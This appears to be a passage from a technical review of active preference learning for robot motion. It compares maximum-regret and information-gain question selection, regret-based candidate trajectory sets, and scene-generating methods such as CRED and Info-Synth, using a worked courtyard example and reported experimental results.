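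The disagreement over the second question also depends on users making no mistakes. If the belief is spread evenly between 0.533 and 1 and the user follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the user answers the question about A and C correctly 75% of the time on average, and the one about A and B 64% of the time. The information gain is 0.22 bits for A and C and 0.07 bits for A and B, so both rules lead to the question about A and C. The rules also agree at β = 5. A large difference in cost makes a question both easier to answer and more important for regret, so the two rules should often agree when users are noisy.

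### The 2020 experiments

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain in three simulated tasks, with 200 runs of ten questions for each task. In the driving task with four features, the two methods did about equally well. Information gain led to more accurate weights. Maximum regret had lower path error between the second and eighth questions, but information gain had slightly lower path error at the end.

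Maximum regret did better when there were more features. In an extended driving task, which added features such as acceleration and the shortest distance to the other car, information gain was ahead at first but improved little after the sixth question. Its median path error ended at about 0.05, with some runs as high as 0.2. With maximum regret, the mean and median errors were close to zero by the eighth question. For the mobile robot with 19 weights, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. Information gain reached a median error of zero by the eighth question, but its mean error was still about 0.15 because some runs still had large errors.

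The questions chosen by maximum regret were also easier for the simulated users. In the first driving task, the users had a 94% chance on average of picking the trajectory with the lower cost, compared with 84% for information gain. In the extended task, the averages were 96% and 92%, and for the mobile robot both were 99%. Information gain was designed to produce easy questions, while the maximum regret score has no term for the user's uncertainty. However, maximum regret chooses two trajectories that are each best for some plausible weight and differ greatly in cost, which makes mistakes rare in the Boltzmann model. Information gain balances how easy a question is against how uncertain its answer is, so it selects a harder question if the answer is expected to be more informative.

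These percentages come from the formula that generated the answers. They show that the trajectories differed in cost, but a person may still find two of them hard to compare. Wilde and colleagues left a user study to future work.

Another weakness of the driving comparison is that the two methods used different candidates. For maximum regret, the robot chose from the 200 optimal trajectories mentioned earlier, and for information gain, from the 500,000 random pairs. Part of maximum regret's advantage could therefore come from the candidate set. Wilde and colleagues write in a footnote that giving information gain the optimal trajectories did not lead to different results, so they kept the original version, but they don't report the numbers. The candidate set clearly mattered in the mobile task, where information gain performed so badly with random paths that they switched to the optimal ones.

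The mobile robot experiment provides the cleanest evidence for maximum regret because both rules chose from the same paths. It also showed the largest gap between them, probably because many of the 19 weights barely affect a given route, so a robot that tries to learn all of them wastes questions. But the experiment scored only the route the robot had asked about, and some of those questions might have helped on the next route.

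The robots in the driving tasks also used different models of the user. For information gain, the robot used the Boltzmann model that had generated the answers, while for maximum regret it used a fixed p of 0.85. This should have favoured information gain, which makes the results for maximum regret more impressive. But it also means that the driving experiments compared systems that differed in more than how they chose questions.

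### Selection since 2025

Recent work still usually selects trajectories by information gain but changes other parts of the method. Merker and colleagues combine information gain with their separate consistency parameter for each feature. If the robot assumes that the user will ignore a feature, a difference in that feature doesn't affect the predicted answer. The gain is then highest for trajectories that differ in the features the robot still needs to learn about.

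Tung and colleagues use a method closer to maximum regret, but without its score. Their robot samples weights from its belief, keeps a few that are as different from each other as possible, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then shows the user the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. As with maximum regret, every trajectory shown is the best one for some weights that are plausible under the robot's belief.

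To compute information gain, the robot has to draw samples from its belief. This is easy with four weights but takes far more computation if a neural network with thousands of parameters replaces the weighted sum. A common workaround is to train several networks separately and use them as the sample. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead restricts the belief to 200 directions in the network's parameter space, represents it as a bell curve, and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The robot can then draw any number of networks from this belief.

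They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each and mostly artificial answers. It predicted held-out answers as well as or better than four other ways of representing the belief, and training was about five times as fast as with separate networks. They also compared information gain with an entropy-based score and with disagreement, which favours questions on which the sampled networks predict different answers. Only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five representations. A score that used just the entropy of the predicted answer would have the same weakness as volume removal, because the answer is hardest to predict when the two trajectories are identical.

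However, when Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train controllers, the controllers from all the active methods performed similarly, so better predictions did not lead to better behaviour.

Choosing trajectories by information gain also makes the questions harder for the user as the robot learns. Dennler and colleagues point out that information gain favours trajectories that the robot's current best estimate rates equally. As that estimate approaches the user's true weights, the user also finds these trajectories harder to tell apart, and sees no sign that the robot is improving. Dennler and colleagues therefore look for queries that let the user see the robot's progress.

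A more direct approach would be to choose the question that leaves the least expected regret. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers this for learning from demonstrations but rejects it because it would take too much computation. For every possible demonstration, the learner would have to update its belief, find the best behaviour for the new belief and evaluate that behaviour's regret.

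For choices between stored trajectories, the calculation is much shorter. There are only two possible answers, and the best trajectory after each is the one with the lowest cost at the new average weight. The robot can pick the question that minimises

Σ_answers P(answer) × (lowest cost of any trajectory at the average weight after that answer).

This is the same as minimising the expected regret, because the expected cost of the user's ideal trajectory doesn't depend on the question. With 200 trajectories, the robot has to find the lowest-cost one 39,800 times, twice for each pair. In the example above, it would ask about A and B, which leaves an expected regret of 0.02. The rule scores each question separately, so if it takes two answers to change which trajectory the robot drives, neither question appears to have any value. Like maximum regret, it is based only on the current scene.

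*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* shows that a robot can be certain of its regret and still not know how to reduce it. A rule that picks the question revealing most about the size of the regret can therefore fail. Suppose the courtyard robot knows that w is either 0.1 or 0.7, with equal probability. It drives C, and its regret is 0.5 in both cases. Asking about B and D would reveal which of them the user wants and remove the regret. But the answer wouldn't tell the robot anything new about the size of its current regret, so this rule would score the question zero.

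Maximum regret has not been tested as thoroughly in recent work. Zhou and Biyik's main comparison leaves it out, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the 2020 driving experiments using the same candidate set and user model for both maximum regret and information gain. The evidence for maximum regret's advantage still comes mainly from simulations by the researchers who proposed it. For now, it looks most promising for a robot that has many weights and needs to learn only one route, and information gain is the safer default for a robot that must reuse its learned weights in new scenes.

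## How should the candidate trajectories be computed in advance?

A robot can only ask users about trajectories it has already computed. In many systems, it also chooses the trajectory it finally drives from the same set, and a set that is good for asking questions can be poor for driving. Some roboticists fill the set with random trajectories, and others use optimal trajectories for weights spread evenly over the possible range. A newer method picks the weights one at a time, each time choosing those for which the existing trajectories might serve a user worst.

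### Random motions

Random motions take the least computation to produce because the robot doesn't have to solve a planning problem. It draws a random sequence of actions, simulates it and records the features. Sadigh et al. and Bıyık et al. both built their questions this way.

Suppose the courtyard robot had only two such motions, one with time 6 and jerk 8 and the other with time 8 and jerk 6. Their costs are 8 − 2w and 6 + 2w, which are equal at w = 0.5. This pair is a slightly better first question for an error-free user than A and D, because the answer cuts the range of weights exactly in half. But both motions are bad to drive, and the user with w = 0.5 would get a cost of 7 instead of 3.

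The question is also much less useful if the user makes mistakes. For a user with w = 0.3, the two random motions differ in cost by 0.8, while A and D differ by 3.5. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this user picks the better random motion 69% of the time and the better of A and D 97% of the time.

In the driving simulations, having hundreds of thousands of random pairs to choose from made up for weak questions, but random paths did badly with the mobile robot that Wilde and colleagues tested. Random generation makes more sense if a designer has already narrowed the motion down to a few settings. In *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024), a four-legged robot sits down and offers its front foot. Each person compares ten pairs of handshakes with random settings, and even poor settings still produce a handshake.

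### Evenly spread weights

If the robot instead plans an optimal trajectory for each of several weights, every candidate is best for some user. The simplest approach is to space the weights evenly or draw them uniformly at random. With the weights 0, 0.5 and 1, the courtyard robot gets D, C and A but misses B. The regret is largest for a user with w = 0.7. For that user, C and A both have a cost of 3.4 and B has a cost of 2.9, so the regret is 0.5.

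Four evenly spaced weights (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) would have found all four trajectories, but only because of the units. If the designer measures jerk in units ten times as large, the boundaries between the equivalence regions move from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.02, 0.13 and 0.29. The same four weights then return D once and A three times, missing B and C, even though the robot's options and the users' preferences haven't changed.

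Evenly spaced weights also waste planning time. With a weighted sum, Wilde and colleagues got as few as 6 distinct trajectories from 200 random weights. Botros and colleagues show the same effect for a vehicle trading path length against discomfort on Dubins paths. Evenly spaced weights gave several nearly identical paths and left a large gap among the available trade-offs. Even spacing puts no limit on the regret, so the robot cannot detect such a gap.

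### Placing weights where the regret could be largest

In *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) proposed choosing the weights by regret. The method aims to choose K weights, and store the best trajectory for each, so that the worst-served user loses as little as possible. Their 2024 journal paper, *Regret-based Sampling*, extended the method to imperfect planners and to robots that already know something about the user.

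Let u(w) be the lowest cost that any trajectory can achieve for a user with weights w. If S is the candidate set, the method tries to minimise

max over w of [ min over P in S of c(P, w) − u(w) ].

The inner minimum is the cost of the stored trajectory that suits this user best, so the bracket is their regret.

With two features, each trajectory's cost is a straight line in w, and u(w) is the value of the lowest line at w. The minimum of straight lines is always concave, so u can bend downwards but never upwards. In the courtyard, u rises steeply from 1 at w = 0 to 2.4 at w = 0.2, then more gently to 3.2 at w = 0.6. It then falls to 2.6 at w = 0.8 and to 1 at w = 1.

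Suppose the robot plans for some weight and gets the trajectory P. The line c(P, w) touches u at that weight and lies on or above u everywhere else, because no trajectory can have a lower cost than the best one. The line is therefore tangent to u. For a user with a different weight, the regret of driving P is the vertical gap between this tangent and u at the user's weight.

The robot can't compute the gap exactly, because it knows u only at the weights it has planned for. But since u is concave, it can't dip below the straight line, or chord, that joins two known points. Between those points,

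regret at w ≤ lowest tangent at w − chord at w.

The right-hand side is largest at the weight where the two tangents cross, and the two trajectories have equal cost at that weight. The robot plans its next trajectory for that weight.

The courtyard robot first plans for the two extreme weights. It gets trajectory D at w = 0 and trajectory A at w = 1, each with a cost of 1, so the chord is flat at a height of 1. The tangents, 1 + 7w for D and 9 − 8w for A, cross at w = 8/15 (about 0.533) at a height of 4.73, so the regret there is at most 4.73 − 1 = 3.73. The robot then plans for this weight and gets trajectory C, which costs 3.07.

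It now has two intervals to consider. Between 0 and 0.533, the tangents of D and C cross at w = 0.2, and the bound is 0.625. Between 0.533 and 1, the tangents of C and A cross at w = 0.7. Their height there is 3.4 and the chord's is 2.33, so the bound is 1.07. The second bound is larger, so the robot plans for w = 0.7 and gets B.

| Solve | Weight on time | Trajectory found | Largest bound left | Where | Actual worst regret |
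| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 | D and A | 3.73 | 0.533 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.533 | C | 1.07 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.7 | B | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | nothing new (C and D tie) | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | nothing new (A and B tie) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.6 | nothing new (B and C tie) | 0 | – | 0 |

The change of units that ruined the even weights doesn't affect the result. With jerk measured in the larger units, the robot plans for the weights 0, 1, 0.103 and 0.189 and again finds D, A, C and B in that order.

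With more features, the robot divides the space of weights into regions with n corners each, where n is the number of features. For three features the regions are triangles. The chord becomes a flat surface H(w) that passes through the known costs at the corners, and the robot finds the largest gap in a region by solving a linear program:

maximise x − H(w), subject to x ≤ w · f(Pᵢ) for every corner i, with w inside the region.

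Here Pᵢ is the trajectory the robot found for corner i. Maximising raises x until it meets the lowest tangent, so x − H(w) is the same gap as before. A computer can solve this small program quickly, without planning any motions. The robot then plans for the weight with the largest gap over all regions and splits the region containing it into at most n smaller ones. It stops after K trajectories, or when the largest bound falls below a limit set by the designer.

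The procedure is greedy, so the first few trajectories it picks are not always the best set of that size. It starts with A and D, which leave a worst regret of 1.67. If the robot had room for only two trajectories, B and C would leave a worst regret of 1.

The bound also applies only to the scene the robot planned for. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* notes that regret bounds don't usually carry over from one set of options to another. Botros and colleagues suggest averaging each feature over many scenes before running the method, which limits the expected regret instead. They don't test this version, and the set could do badly in one courtyard even if it does well on average. The robot would also have to plan in every one of those scenes for each weight.

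Like sampling evenly spaced weights, the method only finds trajectories that are optimal for some weighted sum, so it would never return one like trajectory N. Botros and colleagues hope to extend it to the weighted maximum. That would take more than replacing the weighted sum in the formula, because the lowest achievable weighted maximum isn't concave in w. In the courtyard it is 1.6 at w = 0.2, falls to 1.33 at w = 0.333 and rises to 2 at w = 0.5, so a chord no longer gives a guaranteed lower bound.

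### How many solves are enough?

Even when the robot has only finitely many trajectories to choose from, the method can need more solves than u has straight pieces, contrary to what Botros and colleagues claim. Their claim does hold in the courtyard, where u has four pieces, one for each trajectory that is best for some weights, and four solves find all four.

If we add a fifth trajectory, G, with time 3.15 and jerk 3.15, its weighted sum is 3.15 for every w, so it is the best trajectory for w between 0.575 and 0.617. The graph of u now has five pieces. The first four solves go as before, because G isn't the best trajectory at 0, 1, 0.533 or 0.7. The largest remaining bound is still 0.625, at w = 0.2, so the robot makes its fifth solve there. Neither that solve nor the sixth, at 0.8, finds a new trajectory. The robot finds G only with the seventh solve, at 0.6, and needs two more to bring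 the bound to zero.

This counterexample comes from the invented courtyard, not from the published work, but it agrees with a much older result. With two features, the robot solves for the same weights as a method that Aneja and Nair published in 1979, though possibly in a different order. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) describes the classical version, which takes two neighbouring solutions and weights each feature by how much the solutions differ in the other feature. D and A differ by 8 in jerk and 7 in time, which gives the weight of 8/15 again. According to *A linear bound on the number of scalarizations* (2013), the 1979 method takes exactly 2k − 3 solves after the two extreme ones, where k is the number of solutions to find. *Approaches for Biobjective Integer Linear Robust Optimization* (2023) states the same count as a theorem. The total is therefore seven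 solves for four trajectories and nine for five.

The extra solves check for better trajectories that the robot hasn't found yet. After finding C and D, the robot can't rule out a better trajectory near w = 0.2 until it has planned for that weight. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) shows that solving at the corners of the equivalence regions is enough to avoid missing a better trajectory, but the robot doesn't know where those corners are until it has found the trajectories on either side.

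The mistake does little harm in the courtyard. Without G, the worst-served user has w = 0.6 and a regret of 0.05, well below the bound of 0.33 that the robot reports after five solves. The proof that the worst regret approaches zero as the robot adds more weights doesn't depend on the count either. A designer should let the robot stop when the bound is low enough, not after a fixed number of solves.

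Optimistic linear support, a closely related method used in reinforcement learning, also plans for the weights where known solutions tie, starting with the most promising ones (*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) calls it a state-of-the-art way to cover all linear preferences. Botros and colleagues didn't include it in their experiments, so it is unclear how much of their method's advantage optimistic linear support would have matched.

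### How the sets compare in simulation

Botros and colleagues compared three ways of choosing weights on the Dubins planning problem with random goals. The features were path length and squared jerk, and versions with more features also used the largest jerk and avoidance of risky areas. They estimated the worst regret of each set by checking 1,000 random weights.

The third method in the comparison was Kim and de Weck's adaptive weighted sum method. It finds the largest gap between the trade-offs found so far, then adds a constraint that requires the planner to find a trajectory in that gap. The constraint can make the planning problem harder, and in some discrete problems no trajectory satisfies it. The table gives the average worst regret with four features.

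| Trajectories computed | Even weights | Adaptive weights | Minimum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 14 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Seven trajectories chosen to minimize regret were better than 24 chosen by either of the other methods. The minimum-regret sets were also more dependable. With nine trajectories, their worst regret stayed below 0.28 in 95% of trials, compared with 1.31 for both alternatives.

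The gap was smaller in absolute terms with two features, where seven trajectories gave 0.14 for even weights, 0.10 for adaptive weights and 0.03 for minimum regret. This makes sense because a few points cover the line of possible weights for two features much better than the three-dimensional space for four.

These values depend on the scale of the features, but the conference paper also gives relative regrets. For three features, Botros and colleagues started with the best trajectory for each feature alone, then added more. The worst-served user typically had a path error of 8% with three additions chosen by regret, compared with 16% with ten additions from evenly spread weights.

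The comparison favours the new method somewhat, since it scores the sets on the quantity that the method tries to minimise. An average user loses less from a poor set than the worst-served user does. In a related test with three features, the journal paper measured expected regret, which also came close to zero with even weights once the robot had added 20 trajectories. The new method's advantage is largest for a robot that can store or plan only a few trajectories.

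Planning was not a bottleneck in these tests, since the robot computed 14 trajectories for four features in about half a second. A method that runs the planner fewer times is more useful for a robot arm in a crowded kitchen, where one plan can take seconds or minutes.

### When the planner makes mistakes

The bound assumes that the planner always returns the best trajectory. Many planners don't, and one bad result can end the search early. Suppose the courtyard robot plans for w = 0.533 and the planner fails to find C, returning D instead, with a cost of 4.73. The tangents of D and A cross at exactly this height, so the gap between tangents and chords drops to zero on both sides. The robot stops with only A and D and reports a worst regret of zero, when it is really 1.67.

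Botros and colleagues fix this with two changes. The robot keeps a table of every trajectory it has found and, for each weight, uses the one with the lowest cost, even if the planner returned a different one for that weight. The lowest cost in the table is again a minimum of straight lines, so it is concave and the geometric argument still holds. The robot also keeps planning after all the bounds reach zero, using the weight in the middle of the largest remaining region.

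In the courtyard, the largest region runs from 0 to 0.533, so the robot plans for about 0.267. If the planner works this time, it returns C. In the updated table, C also has a lower cost than D at 0.533, which raises the bound between 0.533 and 1 back to 1.07. The robot next plans for 0.7 and finds B, so the one failure has added one extra solve.

To test the repair, Botros and colleagues used a routing problem in which 20 robots share visits to 20 places, each with a deadline. The two features were the total distance and the number of places reached by their deadlines. Exact planning was too slow, so they used a heuristic that improves a plan step by step, and compared 10 steps of it with 1,000. They measured regret relative to plans made with 10,000 steps.

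The original method made no progress after the first three iterations with either version, and even weights eventually overtook it. The repaired method avoided this and, with the strong heuristic, needed only 7 plans to reach the regret that even weights reached with 22. Its lead was smaller with the weaker heuristic, because poor plans misdirect the choice of the next weight. Botros and colleagues conclude that even weights can be more robust if the planner is unreliable.

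They also prove a guarantee for planners whose trajectories never cost more than α times the lowest possible cost. Let β₀ be the largest ratio, across all regions, of a region's bound to the lowest known cost at its corners. Then for every user, the set contains a trajectory that costs at most α(1 + β₀) times the best one. For example, if the planner is at most 5% off and β₀ = 0.1, that trajectory costs at most 15.5% more than the best one.

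*Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) gives a similar guarantee but starts from a tolerance ε that the designer chooses. The algorithm then computes a set that contains, for every weight, a solution within a factor of (1 + ε)α of the best. In either case, a better candidate set can't make up for the planner's own error α.

### Using what the robot already knows

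Planning for every possible user is wasteful if some are very unlikely. For example, few people care about comfort but not at all about arriving. If the robot has a prior belief about the weights, perhaps from a demonstration, it can multiply the bound in each region by the probability that the user's weights lie there, and plan next for the region with the largest product.

After three solves in the courtyard, the bounds are 0.625 below w = 0.533 and 1.07 above it. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the user's weight is below 0.533. Multiplying each bound by the probability that the weight is in that range gives 0.50 and 0.21, so the robot plans for w = 0.2 next and finds nothing new. With a budget of four solves, it would miss B, which only a user with an unlikely weight would want.

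Botros and colleagues tested this on the Dubins problem with bell-shaped priors. They scored each set by its worst discounted regret, which is a user's regret multiplied by the prior density at their weights. With four features and nine trajectories, minimum regret averaged 0.74 with the prior and 0.84 without it. Evenly spread weights scored 2.09, and weights drawn from the prior scored 1.71 because most of them landed close together near the centre. But with only five trajectories, drawing from the prior was the best method, scoring 2.26 compared with 4.85 for both versions of minimum regret. The prior can't influence the first choice, because there is only one region to choose from.

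They also state that the largest product is an upper limit on the discounted regret. This isn't always true, because a narrow region can have a low total probability but a high density. With G in the courtyard and all weights equally likely, the largest product after six solves is 0.033, but the discounted regret at w = 0.6 is 0.05. The sum of the products over all regions is an upper limit on the expected regret.

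### Does a better set help the robot learn?

A set can cover the trade-offs well without making learning faster. To test the effect on learning, Botros and colleagues simulated users who never made mistakes and answered ten questions about Dubins paths with four features and one fixed goal. The robot used either even-weight or minimum-regret candidates, in sets of different sizes.

Each question paired the winner of the previous question with another stored trajectory, which the robot picked either at random or by maximum regret. To measure how well the robot had learned, Botros and colleagues took the average weights under its belief and computed the relative regret of the trajectory that is optimal for those weights.

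Drawing the simulated users uniformly would have favoured the even-weight sets, because the users would have come from the same distribution as the even weights. Botros and colleagues therefore computed 20 weights with each method and drew the users from the two collections combined.

The minimum-regret sets led to lower errors with both ways of picking the challenger. With the even-weight sets, the error eventually stopped falling because some sets contained nothing close to optimal for certain users drawn from the minimum-regret weights. The minimum-regret sets rarely had this problem, since they contained a nearly optimal trajectory even for users drawn from the even weights.

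Larger sets didn't stop the stalling, and they slightly slowed learning with every method. Botros and colleagues suggest that the extra trajectories hindered the learning algorithm more than they improved the questions. A robot that chose its questions perfectly could ignore the extra trajectories without losing anything, so the slowdown must come from how the robot picks questions or handles its belief.

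Choosing challengers at random could cause this slowdown if many candidates are similar. Suppose the courtyard set also contained ten near-copies of C, and C won the last question. Ten of the thirteen possible challengers would then be near-copies, so the robot would have a 77% chance of asking a nearly useless question. Near-copies can also distort the choice model, which is a separate problem. Even with 20 quite different trajectories, the robot can show at most 11 of them in ten questions if the winner always stays. The slowdown is therefore a reason to avoid redundant candidates, but it doesn't show that small sets are better for a robot that can choose both trajectories.

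The choice of users makes it hard to say how large the benefit would be in practice. Half of the 40 weights came from a method that searches for the users whom a small set serves worst. At least four of those 20 belong to users who care about a single feature, because the method always starts with them. Botros and colleagues consider such users unlikely. If most real users have more moderate tastes, even-weight sets would stall less often than they did here.

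Because the experiment's users made no mistakes, it also couldn't show the effect of how far apart the trajectories are in cost, which is one of the main differences between candidate sets. Minimum-regret sets tend to contain more varied trajectories, so a noisy user might find their questions easier to answer, and the experiment could have understated the advantage of these sets. However, if the robot keeps the winner of each comparison for the next round, a wrong click may keep a bad trajectory in the comparisons for several rounds.

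The experiment doesn't separate the two purposes of a candidate set either, which are to reveal the user's weights and to supply a trajectory to drive. The score is for the optimal trajectory under the learned weights, which the robot might have to plan afresh, but the explanation for the stalling is that the set lacked a nearly optimal trajectory. A robot that can plan again after the last question needs its candidates only to reveal the weights, while one that must drive a stored trajectory also needs a good one in the set, even if it learns the weights perfectly. Scoring both the best stored trajectory and a newly planned one would show whether the stalling comes from poorly learned weights or from the lack of a good stored trajectory.

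Because there is only a single goal, the results give little evidence of how well the learned weights work elsewhere. A, B, C and D are a perfect minimum-regret set for the first courtyard, but they can't distinguish the users with w = 0.85 and w = 0.95. A robot that has to work in many scenes may therefore need extra candidates to tell such users apart, even if it would never drive them.

This comparison did not include random motions, although the journal paper describes the alternative as "randomly generated". Both kinds of set contained only optimal trajectories and differed only in their weights. The best evidence against random motions is still the 2020 results with the mobile robot. Minimum regret is the best-supported choice for a robot that has a reliable planner and must drive one of its stored trajectories. The case for it is much weaker if the robot only needs the trajectories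 to ask good questions and can plan again afterwards.

### Tests with people

Botros and colleagues named user studies as the next step, but nobody seems to have published one that varies only how the robot computes its candidates. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), each participant answered the same 25 stored robot-navigation questions in virtual reality and on two kinds of flat display, so the study compared displays rather than candidate sets.

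Other recent studies compare whole systems. Tung and colleagues asked participants six questions per task in each of three conditions, but their robot generates trajectories and scenes as it learns. Dennler and colleagues had people rank trajectories from three generators and judge how well the robot seemed to adapt and how easy it was to use. Those generators also produce new trajectories between questions. A direct test of the 2024 method would give two groups the same number of stored trajectories and the same rule for choosing questions, and vary only the weights used to plan those trajectories. It would also have to include participants with unusual tastes, because a minimum-regret set should help them most.

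## When should the robot make new trajectories or new scenes during learning?

A robot that computes all its trajectories beforehand fixes its possible questions before it has any information about the user. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) argue that a stored set may cover too little of the range of feature values, especially in long tasks such as routing through streets. The learned weights may then work poorly in new places. Stored questions are still common. For example, the algorithm Zhou and Biyik published in September 2026 takes a pool of ready-made pairs as input.

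For example, once the courtyard robot has established that w is above 0.8, none of its six questions can determine whether w is also above 0.9, and tomorrow's choice between E and F depends on that.

Planning more trajectories in the same courtyard doesn't help either, because A is the best trajectory for weights of 0.82, 0.9 and 0.98. The robot needs another scene or another kind of question.

### Planning for imagined users in imagined scenes

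CRED, which is short for counterfactual reasoning and environment design, adds a search over scenes to the method of choosing trajectories described earlier. To choose a question, the robot does the following:

1. Sample a few very different weights from the current belief.
2. Pick a layout for the scene.
3. Plan the best trajectory in that layout for each of these weights.
4. Compute the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and record the highest.
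5. Use the results so far to pick another layout, and repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. After a set number of layouts, show the user the best pair found, in its own layout.

In step 3, the counterfactual step, the robot works out what it would do if each guess about the user were true. If one of the layouts is tomorrow's courtyard, the robot would choose F for a weight of 0.82 and E for 0.98. The user's choice between F and E then splits the remaining range in half at 0.9.

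Step 5 is difficult because the robot has to plan again to find out how even a small change in the layout affects the information gain. Tung and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation, a search method for quantities that are slow to compute. A statistical model predicts the information gain of untried layouts and how uncertain each prediction is. The robot next tries the layout with the highest predicted gain plus a multiple of its uncertainty, so it explores unfamiliar layouts as well as promising ones.

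Making new scenes works best when a few numbers can describe each scene. In a simulated moon landing, the only number was the wind power, from 1 to 20. For a robot arm carrying coffee over a table, a neural network compressed the positions of seven objects on a four-by-four grid into 20 numbers. For a delivery robot, the search changed the surfaces of the streets along the shortest path. Compression isn't always useful. In the 2025 version, Tung and colleagues got better results by directly searching the 36 adjustable values of a small street network than by compressing them first.

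The search can also favour exaggerated scenes. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and a belief spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the choice between E and F gives only 0.06 bits of information, because the two costs never differ by more than 1. In a courtyard where every time and jerk is ten times as large, the same choice gives 0.76 bits. A designer therefore has to limit the layouts to ones where the user's answer would still be meaningful. CRED also assumes that the user's weights are the same in the imagined scene as in the real one. This assumption may fail if the features don't include closeness to people, since someone who accepts a rough ride across an empty courtyard may not accept one in a crowd.

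### How well CRED works

Tung and colleagues simulated ten users with very different weights. The correlation between true and learned rewards reached 0.998 for the moon landing, 0.979 for the tabletop and 0.906 for navigation. It passed 0.95 within four questions for the moon landing and within ten for the tabletop. Learning took around 16 questions for navigation because the robot had to separate preferences for several kinds of terrain.

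One of the two methods compared with CRED planned for the average weight under the belief and varied the result with random actions. It levelled off at about 0.6, and after about eight questions it stopped finding informative ones. The other method picked the most informative pairs from a stored set and also did worse than CRED. But that set contained random motions rather than optimal trajectories like those of Wilde and colleagues or a minimum-regret set, so the result doesn't show that CRED beats a carefully computed set.

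The simulations give better evidence for changing the scene. When the robot still planned for several sampled weights but stayed in one layout, it learned more slowly or ended with a lower correlation in all three tasks. Choosing layouts at random, with as many layouts as the search had tried, was also worse than CRED in every case but navigation with random motions, which did well. These motions didn't have to reach the goal, so their features varied more, which can make a question useful even when nobody wants the motion, as with the shaky version of A.

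Real people found those questions harder. In the 25-person study, the robot drew the motions as arrows over a picture of the scene and asked six questions per task with each method. The table gives the medians.

| Measure | CRED | Random motions, random layouts | Planning for the average weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
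| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The workload score comes from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. A simulated user can score any motion by adding up its features, but a person who watches a robot wander and stop short of its goal may be unsure what to judge.

CRED's accuracy was significantly higher in every comparison except the one with random motions on the tabletop. That exception is surprising, since the medians are 0.97 and 0.75. The few outliers that Tung and colleagues mention, perhaps from people who didn't follow the instructions, could explain it. The statistical test ranks the participants' differences by size, so if 20 people did better with CRED and the other five did much worse, the test would find no significant difference.

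The study compared whole methods, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the trajectories and how much from the layouts. Still, six questions were enough to reach a median correlation of 0.97 on the tabletop, and people found those questions easier. The second result is encouraging because choosing questions by information gain usually makes them harder as the robot learns.

### Calculating the ideal question

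CRED still plans a handful of trajectories and picks a pair from them. Info-Synth, the method in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026), calculates the two options directly. Sadigh and colleagues had already synthesised trajectories for their questions in 2017, but their search could get stuck. Info-Synth avoids most of the search by using a different model of the user.

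In this model, the user has an ideal point z in the space of options and prefers whatever lies closer to it. For a controller with two settings, z would be the user's favourite pair of settings. The probability of picking option p over option q is

Φ( (‖z − q‖² − ‖z − p‖²) / (σ √(‖z − q‖⁴ + ‖z − p‖⁴)) ),

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and σ sets the amount of noise. If the options are almost identical, the numerator is close to zero and the answer is close to a coin toss. If both are far from what the user wants, the denominator is large and the user is again unsure. The Boltzmann model has no such effect, since it depends only on the difference between the two costs.

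Suppose the belief about z is a bell curve. The robot can then build a question in three steps:

1. Put the midpoint between the options at the mean of the belief, so that both answers are equally likely.
2. Place the options along the direction in which the belief is most spread out, so that the answer resolves as much as possible.
3. Choose a moderate distance from the midpoint. The square root of the belief's total variance is a good starting value, and a one-dimensional search improves it.

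For example, suppose the average belief about two settings is (3, 2), with variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation. The first setting is more uncertain, so the options differ only in that one. The total variance is 5, so each option is √5, or about 2.2, from the average, which gives (5.2, 2) and (0.8, 2). As the belief narrows, the options move closer together.

The calculation takes on the order of Sd² operations for S sampled points and d dimensions, while scoring a pool of P pairs takes on the order of PSd. With 19,900 pairs and four dimensions, scoring the pool takes roughly 5,000 times as many operations. But the shortcut treats the two terms of information gain separately, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best question.

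Nadagouda and colleagues used the method to tune three settings of a simulated wheeled robot that had to follow a curved path. The method had the lowest tracking error in all the experiments, although searching a pool sometimes did about as well. A program, rather than a person, compared the two runs by tracking error, and it chose almost at random only when the errors were similar. So the robot experiment didn't test the claim that people also become unreliable when options are too different.

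A robot with a stored set can use the ideal question to choose which stored pair to show. Nadagouda and colleagues rank the stored pairs by how well each matches the ideal pair as a whole, then compute the information gain for only the best matches. Finding the nearest stored option to each ideal one separately can produce a pair with the wrong midpoint or direction. On human choices between text summaries, their method predicted preferences about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time.

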